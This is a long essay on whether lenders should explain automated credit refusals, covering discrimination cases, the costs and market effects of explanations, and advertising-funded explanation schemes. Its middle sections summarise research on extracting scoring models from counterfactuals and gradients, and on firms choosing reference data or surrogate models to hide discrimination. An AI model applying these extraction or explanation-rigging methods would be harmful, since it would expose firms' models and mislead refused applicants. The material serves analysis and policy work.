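A bank that gives a refused applicant the figures behind its decision can't control who else sees them. The applicant's lawyer may find evidence of discrimination in them, a rival may use them to copy the bank's model, and other applicants may learn how to look creditworthy when they aren't.

### Evidence for a claim

A Finnish case gives lenders some reason to fear a discrimination claim. In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it didn't have to justify its decision, then that it had relied on an outside company's statistical score. He complained to the non-discrimination ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling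 raises Questions about Discrimination*. The man had no record of missed payments, and Svea Ekonomi hadn't looked at his income. His score depended on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

In April 2018 a tribunal ruled that this was multiple discrimination. It banned the method and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did.

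The two findings about sex and language are counterfactual explanations. If the lender had put either one in a letter in 2015, the man would have had his evidence without an investigation. Greene and colleagues point out that counterfactuals can uncover discrimination this way when they include a feature that shouldn't matter. But a counterfactual that leaves out sex doesn't clear the lender, as Wachter and colleagues warned about race. An explanation can therefore hurt a lender in court more than it helps.

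Some lenders don't know what an honest explanation would reveal. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman believed that other lenders used similar scoring. Eight years after the ruling, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported in *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some lenders had never assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law. In another review, FIN-FSA found lenders that used gender or native language to assess credit risk.

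It is hard to find a case that a claimant won because a firm volunteered an explanation. Usually an authority has forced the disclosure. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disabled people's care and called it a trade secret until a federal court ordered the state to disclose it. The claimants' experts then found serious flaws, and in 2016 the judge ruled that the state had violated the claimants' right to due process. That right binds governments, not private lenders, and the state disclosed a whole formula rather than its reasons for refusing one person.

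Claimants can also succeed without an explanation. SafeRent never explained Mary Louis's score of 324, but she and other tenants sued the company for discrimination. It settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. A claim like theirs depends on how a system treats groups of people, which an explanation of one decision can't show.

### Choosing which true answer to give

A firm that has to explain a decision can still choose the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for a fault, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. A bank and a refused applicant are adversaries if she might use the explanation to challenge the decision, and the bank then has a reason to pick an explanation that won't help her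 do so.

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let a firm influence an explanation: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model, and the reference data with which the method compares the applicant. They tested several of these on public data. For a common type of black-box model trained on German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. When they took a typical applicant's counterfactuals from one model and tried them on a second model that had made the same decision, fewer than half reversed that decision. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values for the same patient could be quite different.

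The choice of reference data can hide discrimination. Suppose the invented lender's rule also took 20 points off every woman's score, and half of all applicants were women. If the lender compares a woman with all applicants, the SHAP value for her sex is −20 × (1 − 0.5) = −10. If it compares her only with other women, the value is −20 × (1 − 1) = 0. The lender could then report, using the same model and correct arithmetic, that her sex had no effect on her score. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups, in which changing the reference data moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

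Dishonest firms can use cruder methods to make an unfair model look fair. LIME and SHAP test a model on invented applicants, many of whom look unlike any real person. Researchers have shown that a firm can build a model that recognises these unrealistic cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes another method from earlier research, in which a firm trains many simple models that closely imitate an unfair black box and presents the fairest-looking one as the explanation.

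These experiments show that firms could manipulate explanations, but nobody seems to have measured how often lenders actually choose a method or a reference group because it suits them. Manipulation would also be risky, because a claimant's lawyer can ask a court for the firm's records, and a message proposing to compare women only with women would be very hard to defend.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can run cases through the model should ignore the firm's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't run the model, so a self-serving explanation may be the only evidence she has. The researchers accept that much of their criticism may not apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

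This argument also weakens the case for withholding explanations. If a bank can choose among a hundred accurate counterfactuals, it can explain its refusals with little risk of exposing a weakness in its model. Applicants have more reason than the bank to worry about the bank's freedom to choose.

### Copying the model

Model extraction means reconstructing a firm's model from its outputs or explanations. With a simple model, one applicant can do it. The invented lender's applicant learned that any one of three changes would get her approved: four more years of credit history, credit use 40 percentage points lower, or 40,000 more income. Each change puts her exactly on the boundary between refusal and approval. With three inputs, the boundary of a linear model is a flat plane, and three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane. If Δh, Δu and Δi are the changes in her years of history,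 percentage of credit used and income in thousands, the plane is:

Δh/4 − Δu/40 + Δi/40 = 1

Multiplying by 40 gives the lender's rule:

approve if 10 × Δh − Δu + Δi ≥ 40

The weights 10, −1 and 1 are the lender's own. She still doesn't know that the lender's pass mark is 600, but she can enter anyone's data and predict the decision. She only has to assume that the model is linear and that the lender hasn't rounded its advice.

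Attributions can reveal as much about the weights. The SHAP value for her credit history was −50, with 3 years against an average of 8, so the weight is −50 / (3 − 8) = 10 points per year. If the lender leaves out the average, two customers can still work out the weight by comparing letters. Someone with 5 years of history would have a value of −30, and a 20-point difference over two years also gives 10 points per year. The Bayreuth court doubted that anyone could rebuild a credit score from the item-by-item figures it had ordered. Its doubt is plausible for a bureau's complicated model but would be wrong for a simple one like this.

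Researchers have extracted more complex models too. Some explanation methods for images use the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each input. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, note that one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model. They also found a way to extract neural networks with one hidden layer, which are made up of linear pieces. The attacker searches along a straight line through the possible inputs for places where the gradient jumps. Subtracting the gradients on either side of a jump isolates the weights of one hidden unit. Under some assumptions about the weights, extracting a network with h hidden units takes on the order of h log h requests, however many inputs it has. An attacker who sees only predictions needs at least on the order of d × h requests, where d is the number of inputs.

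Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals instead. They sent people's data to a model, received a decision and a counterfactual for each person, and trained their own neural network on both. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. The table gives results from the review and the counterfactual experiments.

| Model under attack | Explanation | Requests | Result |
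|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that reads handwritten digits | Gradient | 10 | 95% accuracy, which took 1,000 requests with predictions alone |
| Larger network that recognises objects | Gradient | 2.5 million | 81% accuracy, which took 20 million requests without gradients |
| Logistic regression on tumour data | LIME or SHAP | 100 | A close match |
| Network that predicts high incomes | Counterfactual | 250 | About 92% agreement with the original |
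| Network that predicts credit card default | Counterfactual | 250 | About 98% agreement with the original |

The first row overstates the risk, because each gradient contains a number for every pixel in the image. The last row also overstates the effect of counterfactuals, because a copy trained on 4,948 predictions without them agreed with the original 88.5% of the time. That copy was right about only 77.9% of borrowers, almost exactly the share who paid, so it had probably learned to predict that everyone would pay. Adding counterfactuals raised agreement by 10 points.

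Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, went further and made exact copies of decision trees and random forests. Their program starts with the whole range of possible applicants and asks for the closest counterfactual to the one in the middle. The answer reveals a point at which the model splits applicants, so the program cuts the range in two there and repeats the process in each part until no counterfactuals remain. If the model splits input i at s_i points, their analysis implies that the program needs at most this many requests:

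2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (s_m + 1) − 1

With ten splits on each input, Khouna and colleagues' program needs at most 2,661 requests for three inputs and about 52 billion for ten. It needed far fewer in their tests, but they tried random forests only on data with five inputs. The program also needs a service that always finds the closest counterfactual within any range the attacker specifies, and no lender offers customers that.

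### Could a customer do this?

The attackers in these studies can invent as many cases as they like and get an answer to each. A borrower making 250 requests would have to submit 250 loan applications, nearly all with false information, which is fraud. Applications can also lower a credit score. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) suggests a more benign use for a copied model, in which people who can submit only a few applications check their chances before they apply.

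Customers could pool their letters. Aïvodji and colleagues' method doesn't require the attacker to base each request on the previous answer, so 250 real applicants could in principle supply the material. They would also have to share the data the lender held on them. A German campaign called OpenSCHUFA did something similar in 2018, when it asked people to donate their credit reports. Journalists analysed more than 2,000 and found some strange scores, but they didn't recover SCHUFA's formula. The reports contained scores but no explanations, which made the task harder than it would be with counterfactuals.

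Companies that sell scores to other businesses over the internet are more exposed, because a client can send thousands of cases in a day and pass them off as ordinary business. An insurer with a free online quote form is also exposed, even if it doesn't explain its prices, because a rival can request as many quotes as the form allows.

Still, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues wrote in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022) that they knew of no documented attack that explanations had made possible. The 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues covers attacks that researchers devised and tested themselves. Firms may have kept quiet about attacks or never noticed them, but if copying models from the explanations given to customers were common, at least one case would probably have reached a court.

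A firm worried about attackers copying its model can limit requests or add random noise to its explanations, but neither is fully reliable. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and Oksuz and colleagues report a test in which slightly distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another study, stronger noise made counterfactuals much less useful for copying, but a customer who relies on a distorted counterfactual may be refused again. Lenders can reduce the risk more safely by giving each applicant one counterfactual instead of several, though this gives applicants less choice about what to change.

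Explanations can also expose the customer's personal data. Anyone who knows the weight and the average in the invented example can work out from a SHAP value of −50 that the customer has three years of credit history, even if the letter doesn't mention it. Oksuz and colleagues describe a version of this attack that researchers demonstrated on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and recommend that firms protect explanations as carefully as the personal data.

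### Gaming the score

Law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky give the fullest account of gaming in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). An algorithm uses easily measured proxies to estimate something hard to measure, such as whether a person will repay a loan. People game it by changing only the proxies. The firm can respond with new proxies, more proxies, or proxies that people can't easily change, and it can keep the rule secret. People then adapt to the new rule.

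The same advice can lead to gaming or to real improvement. The invented lender's applicant needs to cut her credit use from 55% to 15%, which means paying 4,000 off her cards. If she pays it from her wages, she owes less and is more likely to repay a loan. If she borrows 4,000 from her brother until the lender has checked her file, she gets the same score but is no more likely to repay. Bambauer and Zarsky's countermeasures have a drawback here, because proxies that nobody can change are hard to game but give a refused applicant no recourse.

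*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, treats this as a game in which the firm moves first. It announces a rule f, and a person with data x changes them to whichever x′ maximises:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is what the decision is worth to her and c is the cost of the change. Suppose a loan is worth 500 to each applicant and each extra point costs 10 to fake. Anyone within 50 points of the pass mark will fake the difference. A lender that wants only people with a true score of at least 600 can raise its pass mark to 650, which applicants with lower true scores can't afford to reach. But someone with a true score of 610 now has to spend 400 on faking to get a loan she already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) finds that this burden can be heaviest for groups that are already disadvantaged.

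Disclosure can also help the firm. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared secret and open algorithms in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2023) and found that openness benefits the firm under a broad set of conditions. A proxy that anyone can easily fake, such as GitHub activity in the earlier example, loses its value, so the firm has to rely more on features that affect performance. Capable people then have a reason to invest in those features. In some cases the algorithm predicts better once it is public. Users aren't always better off, since they may have to work harder for the same result.

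Secrecy also has risks for a firm. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers people who guess a hidden rule from the results of others they know. They respond to the wrong rule, so a firm that expected them to respond to the right one can make more mistakes than if it had published the rule.

### What people do when they know the rule

Field evidence supports both the fear of gaming and the hope of improvement. Camacho and Conover (2011) studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who was eligible for welfare benefits. Soon after local officials obtained the formula, an unusually large number of households scored just on the eligible side of the threshold. But the officials had the full formula, and they, rather than the applicants, probably falsified many of the scores.

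In Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) imitated apps that lend money based on how people use their phones. They paid participants according to what an algorithm concluded from their phone use, and participants changed their habits to earn more. The researchers then designed a rule that accounted for how hard each habit was to change. It performed better than a standard rule when people knew how the algorithm worked.

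In an American experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) told some of them that they could view their FICO score, the country's most widely used credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose. This is indirect evidence about explanations, because the borrowers learned a number and not the reasons for a refusal. But it shows that people who attend to a score may respond by paying their bills, which is what a lender wants.

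The risk of explaining a decision therefore depends largely on how easily people can manipulate the inputs. A borrower can't fake years of on-time payments, so a lender loses nothing by telling her that they count. But she can easily manipulate her card balance on a given day. A lender that hesitates to mention the balance should also ask how much weight it deserves, since borrowers can discover how to manipulate it without an explanation.

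### The American record

American lenders have given reasons for refusing credit since 1977, and their industry has survived. FICO publishes the approximate weights of the main categories in its credit scores, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed. Many websites and magazines explain how to raise a score, yet lenders still pay for the scores.

In the 2000s some companies helped people game credit scores by charging them to be added as authorised users to the credit cards of strangers with good records, so that the strangers' history would appear in the customers' files. FICO announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorised users. Many honest users, such as spouses, depended on the shared history, so FICO later reversed this decision and adjusted the score to discount the rented accounts instead. FICO dealt with the abuse by changing its model, and lenders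 continued to give reasons for their decisions.

American law may also have shaped the models. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the duty to supply reason codes pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce clearer codes.

The American record is more reassuring about some risks of a more detailed explanation than about others. An American letter to the invented lender's applicant would cite her short credit history and high card balances. She could tell that both counted against her, but not by how much, or how far she was from approval. Nobody could rebuild the lender's rule from that, so the American experience is almost no evidence about copying from counterfactuals. It is better evidence about gaming, because Americans have long had detailed public advice and simulators that answer what-if questions. American lenders also all have the same duty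 to explain, whereas a firm that volunteers more than its rivals bears the risk alone.

The record is least informative about discrimination claims. Short reasons rarely expose a biased model, because a lender can truthfully cite a lawful factor, such as a woman's debts, even if it treated a man with the same debts differently.

### The legal risk of silence

An American lender can lose a lawsuit for explaining too little. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a car finance company that had told a refused applicant only that his credit references were insufficient. The company's real objection was that his credit history was too short, and the court found that the stated reason could have misled him.

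Verma and Dickerson wrote in 2021 that vague law and lax enforcement gave firms in Europe little incentive to explain. The law has since become clearer, and firms can no longer decide for themselves that trade secrecy excuses them from explaining. German authorities have also fined two financial companies for failing to explain card refusals. According to *bank fined for gdpr breach*, by the law firm MTR Legal, the bank in the Berlin case described its scoring procedure in general terms and said nothing about the customer's own application. The regulator thought the bank should have told the customer the main reasons for the refusal. The bank's fine is the 301st largest of the 3,050 GDPR fines in Enforcement Tracker. When he announced the larger fine in Hamburg, the head of the city's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) said that a firm whose software makes decisions about people must be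 able to explain the main reasons intelligibly.

Silence can also lead to a wider investigation, as it did when the non-discrimination ombudsman examined Svea Ekonomi's whole scoring method. Finland's data protection ombudsman also investigated the company and in 2019 ordered it to explain the logic of its automated decisions to another complainant, according to the European Data Protection Board's online notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

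A lender with a lawful model therefore has little legal reason to withhold a short explanation. But a lender that suspects its model discriminates may well save money by staying silent until someone investigates, unless regulators inspect models without waiting for a complaint. Most refused applicants never complain, the known fines for silence are modest, and an honest letter might give every one of them a claim.

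## What explaining costs and what it earns

Even a lender with nothing to hide has to pay to produce explanations. Greene and colleagues suspected that consumers get so few explanations mainly because no firm had found a way to profit from them. Testing that idea requires estimating what an explanation costs and what it earns, and neither is well measured.

### What a firm has to pay for

Basic explanation software, such as SHAP and LIME, is free, so Mohammadi and colleagues set the technical cost of explaining to zero in their economic model of competing firms. But Verma and Dickerson, who had used these tools at companies, wrote in 2021 that the free versions were too slow for the amounts of data that banks and hospitals hold, and that most explanation software could not handle models built to run across many computers. Small and medium-sized firms also lacked the resources to do much about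 these problems. Faster versions have appeared since, particularly for models made of decision trees.

Most of the other costs are wages. Someone has to check that the explanations match what the model does, and a lawyer has to approve the wording. An applicant may also write back that her debts are lower than the letter states, and an employee then has to open the file, correct it and run the model again. Huang and Grote want case workers to help applicants question a model, and employing them would cost even more.

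A lender has to repeat much of this work when it replaces its model, because the new one may refuse the same people for different reasons. If the lender has promised to honour its old advice for six months, it also has to keep the old model running.

Greene and colleagues add the cost of handling withdrawn consent and deleted data, but don't estimate it. SHAP compares each applicant with a reference group, usually of real past applicants. If some of them ask a European lender to erase their data, the lender may have to remove them from the group and recalculate the averages. The lender also needs a record of each decision in case a customer disputes the explanation, so it has to work out what it may keep when a customer asks it to delete everything.

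### Official estimates

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the cost of California's draft rules on automated decisions. They assumed that a software developer at $91.14 an hour would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, which comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business in the first year. They expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. Because they didn't know how many businesses the rules would cover, they averaged three scenarios, ranging from 13,082 to 52,326 businesses, and estimated a total first-year cost of $835 million.

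Only part of this money would pay for explanations. The draft also required businesses to test certain systems for discrimination, notify consumers before using automation, and let them opt out. Behnke and colleagues expected that answering consumers' questions about a decision would cost less than the testing or the opt-outs. Their estimate excludes work that earlier law already required.

The number of hours is an informed guess, since nobody timed a business doing the work. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), an article from the state's chamber of commerce, cites a report that found the assessment had underestimated the pay of employees and outside auditors. As a lobby group, the chamber has an interest in high estimates, but the objection is reasonable because a bank would probably involve lawyers who charge more than $91 an hour.

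California's privacy agency later narrowed the rules, a change it expected to save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the earlier cost estimate (National Law Review, 2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. These totals cover the whole package of rules, in which cybersecurity audits had been the most expensive item.

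Even the original figures look modest for a large lender. At the midpoint of about $27,000, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay 27 cents per application in the first year and between 4 and 8 cents afterwards. A lender with 1,000 applications would pay $27 each in the first year, a more serious expense on a small loan. These costs can account for a small firm's failure to explain its decisions, but not a large bank's.

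It is harder to say whether the money is well spent. Behnke and colleagues put no dollar value on the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, and the benefits they did quantify come from preventing cybercrime.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) for the new credit directive listed decisions "based on opaque algorithms" among its concerns about lending. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, from the same year, estimated that compliance would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. An organisation using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Neither estimate covers the right to an explanation in Article 86, because legislators added it later.

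### Whether explanations win customers

A firm might recover these costs if explanations made customers buy more or complain less. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John studied one-sentence explanations of why people were shown an online advertisement. In a trial on a loyalty programme's shopping site, telling some members that the site had recommended a product because of their own clicks there raised clicks on the product by 11% and revenue from it by 38%. In other experiments, people became less interested in buying when they learned that the advertiser had tracked them across other websites or had guessed something about them.

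An explanation can increase sales considerably when customers find the reason acceptable. A firm that tests its explanations by their effect on sales will learn to show the acceptable ones and drop the rest, which makes it harder for anyone to find out about the tracking.

Refused applicants are in a different mood from shoppers, and the nearest evidence on how they respond to explanations comes from *How Much Information?* (2016), in which Kizilcec ran an experiment with 103 students on an online course. Classmates marked their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks for bias. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received a short explanation of the adjustment. When the explanation also included the raw marks and the details of the calculation, the benefit faded. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process equally with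 or without an explanation.

That is encouraging for a lender that sends short explanations to disappointed applicants, though the sample was small and the study concerned grades, not loans. Another study gives the lender less reason to spend money on improving its explanations. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people invented decisions about matters such as loans and car insurance, with explanations in four styles. The style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed unless people saw several styles and could compare them, which an applicant normally can't do because they see only one letter.

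Explanations can also put people off. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) tried 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation on 78 users of a film website, and some explanations made users less keen to see the film than no explanation did. One of the most persuasive types showed how people with similar tastes had rated the film. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) later found that explanations of this type led readers to overestimate how much they would like a book, so readers might buy books that disappoint them.

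None of these experiments followed refused borrowers to see whether they complained or applied again, so explaining a refusal could help or hurt a lender. Americans who looked up their credit scores in the student loan experiment made fewer late payments, which benefits lenders. But participants in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment felt more able to challenge a decision when they had more detail, and a lender has to pay staff to deal with challenges. A lender could find out by sending two versions of its refusal letter at random and counting the calls, complaints and new applications over the following year.

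### Why competitors might explain only in part

Suppose customers do like explanations, and explanations cost nothing. Competition ought then to push firms to explain everything. Mohammadi and colleagues built a mathematical model of two competing firms and found that it may not. In their model, a customer's benefit from buying from a firm is:

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is what the product is worth to her in any case, q is its quality, and p is its price. θ is how much she cares about quality, from 0 to 1. The last term is what she loses if the explanation doesn't suit her. Her preferred kind of explanation is a point x on a line from 0 to 1, the firm's method is a point e on the same line, and t is how much a mismatch bothers her. ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A full explanation suits everyone, so the last term is zero when ξ is 1.

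Each firm's profit is its price times its market share, minus the cost of quality, βq². The firms first decide whether to explain, then choose their quality, then set their prices.

If the two firms use very different methods, one at each end of the line, some customers will pay extra for the kind of explanation they prefer. Fuller explanations weaken this loyalty because either firm can then satisfy anybody. The firms have less to distinguish them and start to undercut each other. In a market where customers choose mainly by explanation and both firms explain at the same level, the assumptions imply a price of t(1 − ξ) and this profit for each firm:

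t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β)

The table shows what happens when t and β are both 1.

| Level of explanation | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.243 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.043 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Customers do better with each step down the table because they pay less and understand more. But above about 98.6%, both firms lose money because the price no longer covers what they spent on quality, and they leave the market. A law requiring full explanations, though meant to help customers, could therefore leave them with neither the product nor the explanation.

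Without regulation, both firms in this market would choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), or about 97% in the example. They would earn more if both explained half as much, but neither could gain by cutting back alone.

The title *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* sounds more hostile to regulation than the paper's results are. Mohammadi and colleagues compared a mandate with a softer rule, under which the regulator sets a level of explanation and each firm decides whether to offer it. At a well-chosen level, the mandate never produced less total welfare (profits plus customers' benefits) than the softer rule, and it often produced more. It added nothing where customers cared little about explanations or quality was cheap. Under the softer rule, when customers chose mainly by explanation, at most one firm explained, the one with the better product.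 An unregulated market did better than a regulated one only in a simplified version of the model with two possible prices and two possible qualities.

The best level for a mandate can be quite low. If both firms use the same method, it is 4/(9βt), capped at full explanation, which gives 44% in the example. Above that level, the model has no stable outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues count this against fuller explanations, but instability does not imply that customers would suffer, and they might benefit from a price war while it lasted.

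Lending differs from this market in a more basic way. Every customer in the model buys from one of the firms, so the model leaves out applicants who are refused, the people who most need an explanation. Customers in the model also know how well each firm explains before they choose, whereas a real applicant usually finds out after the lender turns her down. If few people choose a lender for its refusal letters, better letters can't do much to make lenders compete harder on price.

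Mohammadi and colleagues also treat an explanation as a feature that customers enjoy, like a better screen on a phone. Their model leaves out the main reasons for requiring explanations by law, which are to help people correct errors, such as a wrong debt figure, and discover discrimination.

Some of the model's other assumptions may make explanations look better than they are. It assumes that explanations cost nothing, don't help competitors copy the software, and don't make it less accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues base the last assumption on Rudin's argument that simple models often predict as well as complex ones. If a lender had to use less accurate software to explain its decisions, a mandate would be more expensive than the model suggests. The harm from full explanations comes from price competition so fierce that both firms fail, and it doesn't depend on these assumptions, which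 favor explanations.

No law on refused loans requires anything close to a full explanation. American and European rules both call for an explanation short enough for the applicant to use, so they already favour partial explanations, for reasons unrelated to price wars.

### Charging for explanations

The simplest way to earn money from an explanation is to sell it. Greene and colleagues compare this to how credit bureaus have long given people some free reports and charged for more. They note that a fee would also discourage fraudulent requests and reduce the risk of exposing bias in a model, which benefits the firm but gives regulators a good reason to object.

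The law leaves little room for such a fee. Europeans can normally get the information the GDPR entitles them to for free, although a firm may charge for extra copies. Americans refused by a lender because of a credit report can get that report free if they ask within 60 days. The three largest American credit bureaus have also let everyone check their reports free every week since April 2020, at first as a temporary pandemic measure. The bureaus and FICO still sell subscriptions, but these now have to offer extras such as alerts, additional scores and simulators.

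Firms could also sell collections of explanations to researchers or other companies that might want to know, for example, why banks in one region refuse small businesses. Greene and colleagues mention this option but expect more from advertising.

### Advertisements beside the explanation

They propose an "explanation platform" to connect firms that make automated decisions, the people who receive the explanations, and advertisers. In their main example, an employer rejects the job applicant whose CV lacked Python and sends that explanation to the platform, possibly with some data about her. Advertisers have already set how much they will pay to appear beside certain keywords, and an automatic auction picks the highest bidder in less than a tenth of a second. The applicant then sees the reason for her rejection next to an advertisement for a Python course.

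Greene and colleagues think advertisers would value this space because a rejected applicant has a goal and has just learned what is keeping her from it. They assume she would click about as often as someone using a search engine, while an accepted applicant would click about as often as people do on ordinary banner advertisements. In finance, that means 2.56% of rejected applicants would click, with advertisers paying $3.44 a click, compared with 0.52% of accepted applicants at $0.86 a click.

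| Decisions explained | Explanations a year | Estimated revenue | Revenue per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card applications | 75.5 million | $1.6 million | 2 cents |
| Job applications to Google | 3 million | $147,000 | 5 cents |
| US college applications | 57 million | $2.26 million | 4 cents |

These sums are tiny. If the platform kept the same share as Google's advertising network, all the card issuers in the United States together would earn about $1.1 million a year. Even a lender that kept all the revenue would need to explain more than a million decisions to cover the lower of California's first-year cost estimates. Some clicks are worth far more than average, up to $320 in finance, but at ordinary prices advertising would not make a reluctant bank eager to explain its decisions.

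The platform would also have to decide how much detail to pass on to advertisers. A standard label such as "increase in income" is easier to bid on than "$4,000 more a month" and reveals less about the applicant, but it is also much less useful to her. In lending, the likely advertisers include bankruptcy lawyers and debt consolidation firms, so an applicant might reasonably not want them to know she was refused.

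### When a refusal earns money

Greene and colleagues worried that their own idea could be abused, so they simulated the abuse. They trained a model on the German loan data, generated counterfactual explanations for 330 applicants, and scaled the results up to all American credit card applications. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times the usual price for explanations that mentioned property, housing, employment or a telephone. They then tested several ways a lender could earn more. The revenue figures imply the refusal rates in the table.

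| What the lender does | Applicants refused | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the explanation software normally | 12% | $4.5 million |
| Prefers explanations with valuable features | 12% | $9.4 million |
| Adds a telephone to every explanation that lacks one | 12% | $11.2 million |
| Raises the pass mark | 66% | $14.7 million |
| Raises the pass mark and adds the telephone | 66% | $45.1 million |

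The last two rows are alarming but not very plausible for a lender. Raising the pass mark brings in about 25 cents for each additional person refused, or 84 cents if every explanation mentions a telephone. Most of these people would have repaid a loan, and the interest would have been worth far more. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they did not subtract this lost business. The danger is greater where a rejection costs the organisation little. Universities can even benefit from rejecting more applicants, because a lower acceptance rate may improve their rankings. A dishonest company could advertise fake jobs and earn money from every rejection.

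Choosing profitable explanations is a more realistic temptation for lenders, since it doubles their revenue in the simulation without losing them any borrowers. An employer could do the same. Suppose a rejected candidate could have got an interview by either learning Python or taking a degree at a leading business school. Both explanations are true, but the business school may pay the employer more for advertising, so the employer tells her about the degree. She could lose two years and a lot of money without any way of knowing that a cheaper option existed.

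Adding a telephone to the advice is harder to defend, but it would seldom make the advice false, because an applicant who raised her savings and also got a telephone would usually still qualify. The size of these gains depends on the assumption that some features are worth ten times as much as others. If the gap were smaller, a firm would be less tempted. A firm that misled people too often might also lose their trust, and they would then click less.

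Greene and colleagues also take a moral objection seriously. If a firm owes people an explanation out of respect for them, it seems wrong to provide one only when an advertiser pays. They don't settle the question, but suggest that rules and audits might make the practice acceptable. They also describe gentler uses, in which nobody has been refused anything. For example, a property website could tell a landlord that a fireplace and WiFi would let him charge 10% more rent, and sell a builder the ad space beside this advice.

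### The business that already exists

Greene and colleagues presented the platform as a concept and tested it only in simulations. Credit Karma, an American company, has long run a business with some of the same parts. It gives people free credit scores, the factors that affect them and a simulator, and shows offers of loans and credit cards on the side. Lenders pay when a user takes up an offer, which is worth much more to them than a click. Intuit, which owns Credit Karma, reported $2.3 billion in revenue from it in the year to July 2025, more than a thousand times what Greene and colleagues expected from explaining credit card decisions.

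Credit Karma does not make lending decisions itself. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had still misled users by telling them they were "pre-approved" for offers when almost a third of those who applied were then refused. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

Credit Karma doesn't decide who gets a loan, so it has no reason to refuse anyone in order to show more advertisements, and it can't tell a user why a particular bank turned her down. It can explain her general score and suggest another card, and lenders pay for the suggestion.

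## Whether consumers know of their rights and use them

In Europe, a customer usually gets an explanation of an automated decision only if she asks for one. Greene and colleagues suspected that few customers asked, but they had no figures. A refused applicant first has to know that software was involved in the decision and that she can demand an explanation. Then she has to ask, get a usable answer and act on it. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but never all of them for the same group of people.

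| Step | Best figure | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that software took part | 16% say they have met an automated credit decision | US adults, 2025 |
| Knowing of the right | 41% had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions | People in the EU, 2019 |
| Asking | 18% had used their right to see their data, for any reason; no figure for explanations | People in the EU, 2019 |
| Getting a usable answer | 4 of 26 insurers explained how any factor affected the price | Five EU countries, 2018 to 2021 |
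| Acting on the answer | No figure | |

These figures come from different countries, years and kinds of decision, so multiplying them would not give a valid estimate of how many refused applicants reach the last step.

### Knowing that software took part

Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) questioned a representative sample of 4,073 American adults. It found that 46% said they had encountered AI in a financial company's customer service chatbot, but only 16% said they had encountered it in a credit decision. Another 16% weren't sure whether they had encountered it anywhere. People notice a chatbot because they talk to it, but they don't see a lender's scoring model at work. Consumer Reports thinks AI has probably played a larger part in people's finances than they realise.

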